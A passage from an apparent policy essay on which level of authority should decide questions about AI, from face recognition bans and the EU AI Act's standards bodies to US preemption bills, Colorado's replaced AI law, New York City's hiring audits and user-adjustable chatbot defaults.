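| Balance of errors in a welfare-fraud model | Mostly | Yes | Only with national safeguards | Yes |
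| How a chatbot discusses religion | Mostly | Yes | Only if each user chooses | Yes |

A frontier model released in one country can reach users in every other country within hours, so a local decision to release it is a decision for everyone. Release decisions therefore belong with national governments and, as far as they can agree, with international bodies. A state or city can still decide whether its own schools and police use the model.

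Face recognition suits local choice better, since a town with little crime may reasonably put more weight on privacy than a city with many unsolved shootings. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019. But *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities had banned. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. A sensible division of authority would let cities ban the technology, stop neighbouring forces from helping police evade a ban, and forbid every force to arrest someone on a match alone. Detroit's police accepted the rule on arrests in a 2024 settlement.

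A welfare-fraud model can miss faulty claims or cause needless investigations, and a city could choose its own balance between these errors. Dutch cities receive a fixed national budget for welfare and keep what they don't spend, so missed claims cost the city rather than the national treasury. This satisfies Oates's condition, but it also rewards a city for investigating too much, which harms applicants, who are a small share of its voters. National law therefore has to limit how intrusive the investigations are and forbid discrimination. Within those limits, Amsterdam was entitled to try Smart Check and to stop it.

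The lowest suitable level for deciding how a chatbot discusses religion is the individual user, because the conversation mostly affects that person. One user may want an answer based on Catholic teaching, while another may want a historian's account of the same belief. If a town or country decided instead, its majority could make the chatbot praise one faith to people who reject it. Common limits are still necessary where a user's choice affects others, such as when someone wants help harassing neighbours of another faith.

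### Standards bodies and the AI Act

Delegating a decision often moves it to a different kind of institution rather than to a more local one. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, but legislators left many of its value judgments to others. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) trace who makes them in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission updates the list of high-risk uses. National authorities decide when a system is dangerous enough to withdraw. Standards bodies write technical standards, and the law presumes that a company that follows them has met the requirements they cover. Where the standards leave a question open, the company answers it, and in most cases the company also certifies its own system.

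These actors have to decide how accurate a high-risk system must be, how thoroughly to test it, and whether false positives or false negatives are worse. They also decide how much residual risk is acceptable, which Article 9 of the Act does not define. The company must then tell its customers what risk remains. An employer who buys a hiring tool with this information decides whether to impose the risk on job applicants, who may never learn of it.

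Orwat and colleagues doubt that these bodies have the authority to make such decisions. The European standards organisations are private, and courts and parliaments have little control over them. Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while charities and the people affected usually can't. The organisations also have little experience of interpreting fundamental rights. A court that restricts a right has to ask whether the restriction serves a public interest and whether a milder measure would do, whereas a company making the same decision weighs the right against its profits.

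Different companies will also choose different levels of protection. Oates's theorem does not support this variation, because the levels reflect the companies' preferences rather than those of the people affected. Two job applicants on the same street could have different protection because their prospective employers bought different software.

A defender can reply that no parliament could set an error rate for every kind of system, and that someone has to turn "appropriate accuracy" into a test an engineer can run. The Commission can also issue its own specifications if the standards are inadequate. In a case about toy safety in March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to obtain the standards behind EU law, which makes it easier for outsiders to criticise those standards.

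Orwat and colleagues go too far when they suggest that accepting a certain percentage of rights violations means treating the people affected as having less than equal worth. Criminal courts convict some innocent people, but a country that keeps its courts does not deny those people's equality as long as it tries to prevent mistakes and corrects them. The argument is much stronger when a company knows that its system's errors fall mostly on one group and sells the system anyway.

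The standards are also late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, but the first one written for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. The delay was a main reason the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Even when finished, the standards may not settle the value judgments. If a standard specifies how to document a decision about residual risk but not how much risk is acceptable, each company will still choose its own level.

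### One American rulebook or many

In the United States, the dispute is about preemption, in which national law displaces state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) follows the dispute from the Senate's rejection of a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the latest bills.

| Date | Measure | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Suspend them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
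| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| June 2026 | House draft, the Great American AI Act | Displace those on developing models for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House | Bar new duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override them |
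| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Keep those that are stronger than the national minimum |

An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it is not a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president cannot eliminate state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency cannot eliminate state laws either.

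The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, treated building a model separately from using it. States could still regulate use, and general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, would remain in force. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help to enforce. It would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

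Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt less state law. It would stop states from adding duties to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo independent checks and report incidents. It also defines acceptable risk unusually directly. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a very large developer would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess whether it has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to expected-value reasoning. A state whose voters wanted extra protection against rare disasters could not require developers to be checked against a stricter standard.

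In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the draft, whose text was not public. Such a law would be much stronger than the House bills, so states would get more in return for giving up their own laws.

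The first argument for a single rulebook is cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that estimate is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. That count matters less for frontier safety, where AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines laws in only three states.

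The better argument for one rulebook is democratic, since a national law could give voters in every state a say. A developer can't easily build a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for the whole country. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out its frontier law affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Voters in Ohio have no say in those choices.

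Supporters of a floor answer that a national law may be weak or soon out of date. In September, a coalition asked Congress to set binding standards and let states go further, in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026). Two proposals announced on 19 November would do so. Trahan announced a version of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve more protective state laws. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither proposal came with full legal text.

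Some developers accept much of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption should be "surgical" and leave matters such as child safety to the states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He sees room for national rules to displace state ones on child safety, deepfakes and labelling, but not on frontier safety.

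Frontier models have the largest effects across borders, but Mowshowitz's position is still consistent with the test for local choice if those effects are mainly dangers. States left to themselves will then do too little, because they ignore the benefits of safety to people elsewhere. A federal floor corrects this and still lets any state do more. A ceiling makes more sense if the main effect across borders is the burden of regulation, for example if one state's rules delay a useful medical model for patients in the other 49. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will therefore tend to disagree about preemption, even if they share a theory of federalism.

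A floor also requires someone to decide which law is "more protective". A 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than a 72-hour one. But suppose a state makes developers publish all their safety tests, while national law lets them withhold details that could help attackers. Each side could call its own rule more protective, and a court would probably have to choose. American car pollution law has long used a different approach to limit the number of standards. California can seek permission to set stricter ones, and other states can copy them, so manufacturers faced two sets of rules instead of 50. But in 2025 Congress revoked several of California's permissions, which shows that a national majority can withdraw such an arrangement.

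### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Users also had to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked legislators to simplify it, and they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

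The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. Three days later the court suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that legislators had passed by an overwhelming majority.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
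|---|---|---|
| Duty to take care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company uses an automated system | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

The replacement for the Colorado AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about a person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that anyone reviewing a decision must have authority to overturn it and must not simply defer to the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before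 enforcement. The attorney general's office filed draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

The new law does more to help individuals than to reveal patterns of discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 40% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. Each rejected woman gets a notice and can ask for a review, but nothing in her file shows the gap, and the employer no longer has to look for it. Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and the new one divides liability between developer and user according to fault. But a woman has to find out that she has a case before she can sue. For similar reasons, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the loss of the duty of care and the assessments.

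It is hard to say how much of Colorado's decision to repeal and replace its AI Act was its own. Businesses had complained about the original law from the start, and the state's governor had doubts. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions outside pressure, including the Trump administration's campaign and the EU's decision to delay its rules. Other states learned something about the politics of regulating AI from Colorado's experiment, but the law was repealed before it took effect, so nobody found out whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

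### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on software to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is being used. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply. The city left employers, applicants and the public to judge what ratio is acceptable.

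For that to work, the figures have to be public. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these figures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's law covers only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh every other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so the students could not tell whether the other employers were exempt or had ignored the law.

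Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, whereas a published ratio of 0.5 may lead to a lawsuit for disparate impact. In interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, Lara Groves and colleagues found in 2024 that its vague definitions had left auditors and companies to decide much of what it meant.

The city itself rarely checked whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors checking the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. Most test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. A local government may know its residents' values well and still lack the staff to enforce a technical law. This supports having a national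 agency inspect the tools while cities decide what results they will accept, a division that the test for local choice does not capture.

### Adjustable chatbots

Companies delegate decisions inside their products too. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody outside OpenAI can change the highest ones, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Businesses that build products on the model can change others, and users can change many of the rest, including the model's tone and some of its defaults. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude similarly combines a short list of absolute prohibitions with many default behaviours that businesses and users can adjust. It also protects users against businesses. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if a business tells it to.

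A Catholic school could tell a chatbot to explain the sacraments as the Church teaches them, and a user elsewhere could ask for a sceptic's view. A chatbot can explain what a teaching means to believers without claiming that the teaching is true.

Researchers call the wider aim pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect different values:

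- An Overton pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- A steerable model answers from whichever perspective a user selects.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

If asked whether abortion is wrong, an Overton model would describe the main positions. A steerable model would answer as a Buddhist or a secular liberal might, if asked to. If 60% of a population thought abortion wrong, the third model would say so in 60% of its answers, which is useful for simulating a survey but odd as advice. Each approach still requires someone to make a value judgment. For an Overton model, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A steerable model may also reduce Buddhists to a stereotype.

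Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that the usual training on people's preferences made models match the spread of human opinion less well. Two studies from 2025 found similar problems. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,209 Americans judge eight models' answers to 60 contested questions, then scored each model by the share of distinct viewpoints whose holders felt represented. A perfect score may not be desirable, because a short answer cannot cover every view, but the models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, which means that on average they left out more than half of the viewpoints. Sorensen and colleagues reported that standard training could also make models worse at adapting to examples of what a particular user or group prefers, and developed a method that improved this ability.

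### Who sets the bounds

In a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues examined how far such adjustment should go. A model that adapts to its user can be more useful and can serve people whose needs a single default doesn't meet, but it may also encourage dependence, collect intimate data and confirm a user's prejudices. Kirk and colleagues propose three layers: legal limits that nobody can waive, further rules set by companies and other organisations, and users' preferences within both. This resembles subsidiarity, with the individual as the lowest level.

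At present companies mostly decide which behaviours belong in which layer, though legislators have fixed some limits, such as bans on generating child abuse images. Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey wanted tailored political content, but OpenAI refused to allow it. The test for local choice supports that refusal, because mass persuasion affects voters who never used the chatbot. But OpenAI made the decision alone, and by the same reasoning those voters should have a say through a public body.

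Control over defaults matters almost as much as control over limits. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees hired shortly before the change, although everyone was free to choose. If people treat chatbot settings similarly, a company that decides how its chatbot discusses religion by default is deciding for most of its users. It could reduce that influence by asking people what they prefer when they first raise the subject, or by letting churches, schools and humanist groups publish settings that their members can adopt. The company would still set the limits in either case, though legislators and courts have better authority to decide what one person's chatbot may do to somebody else.
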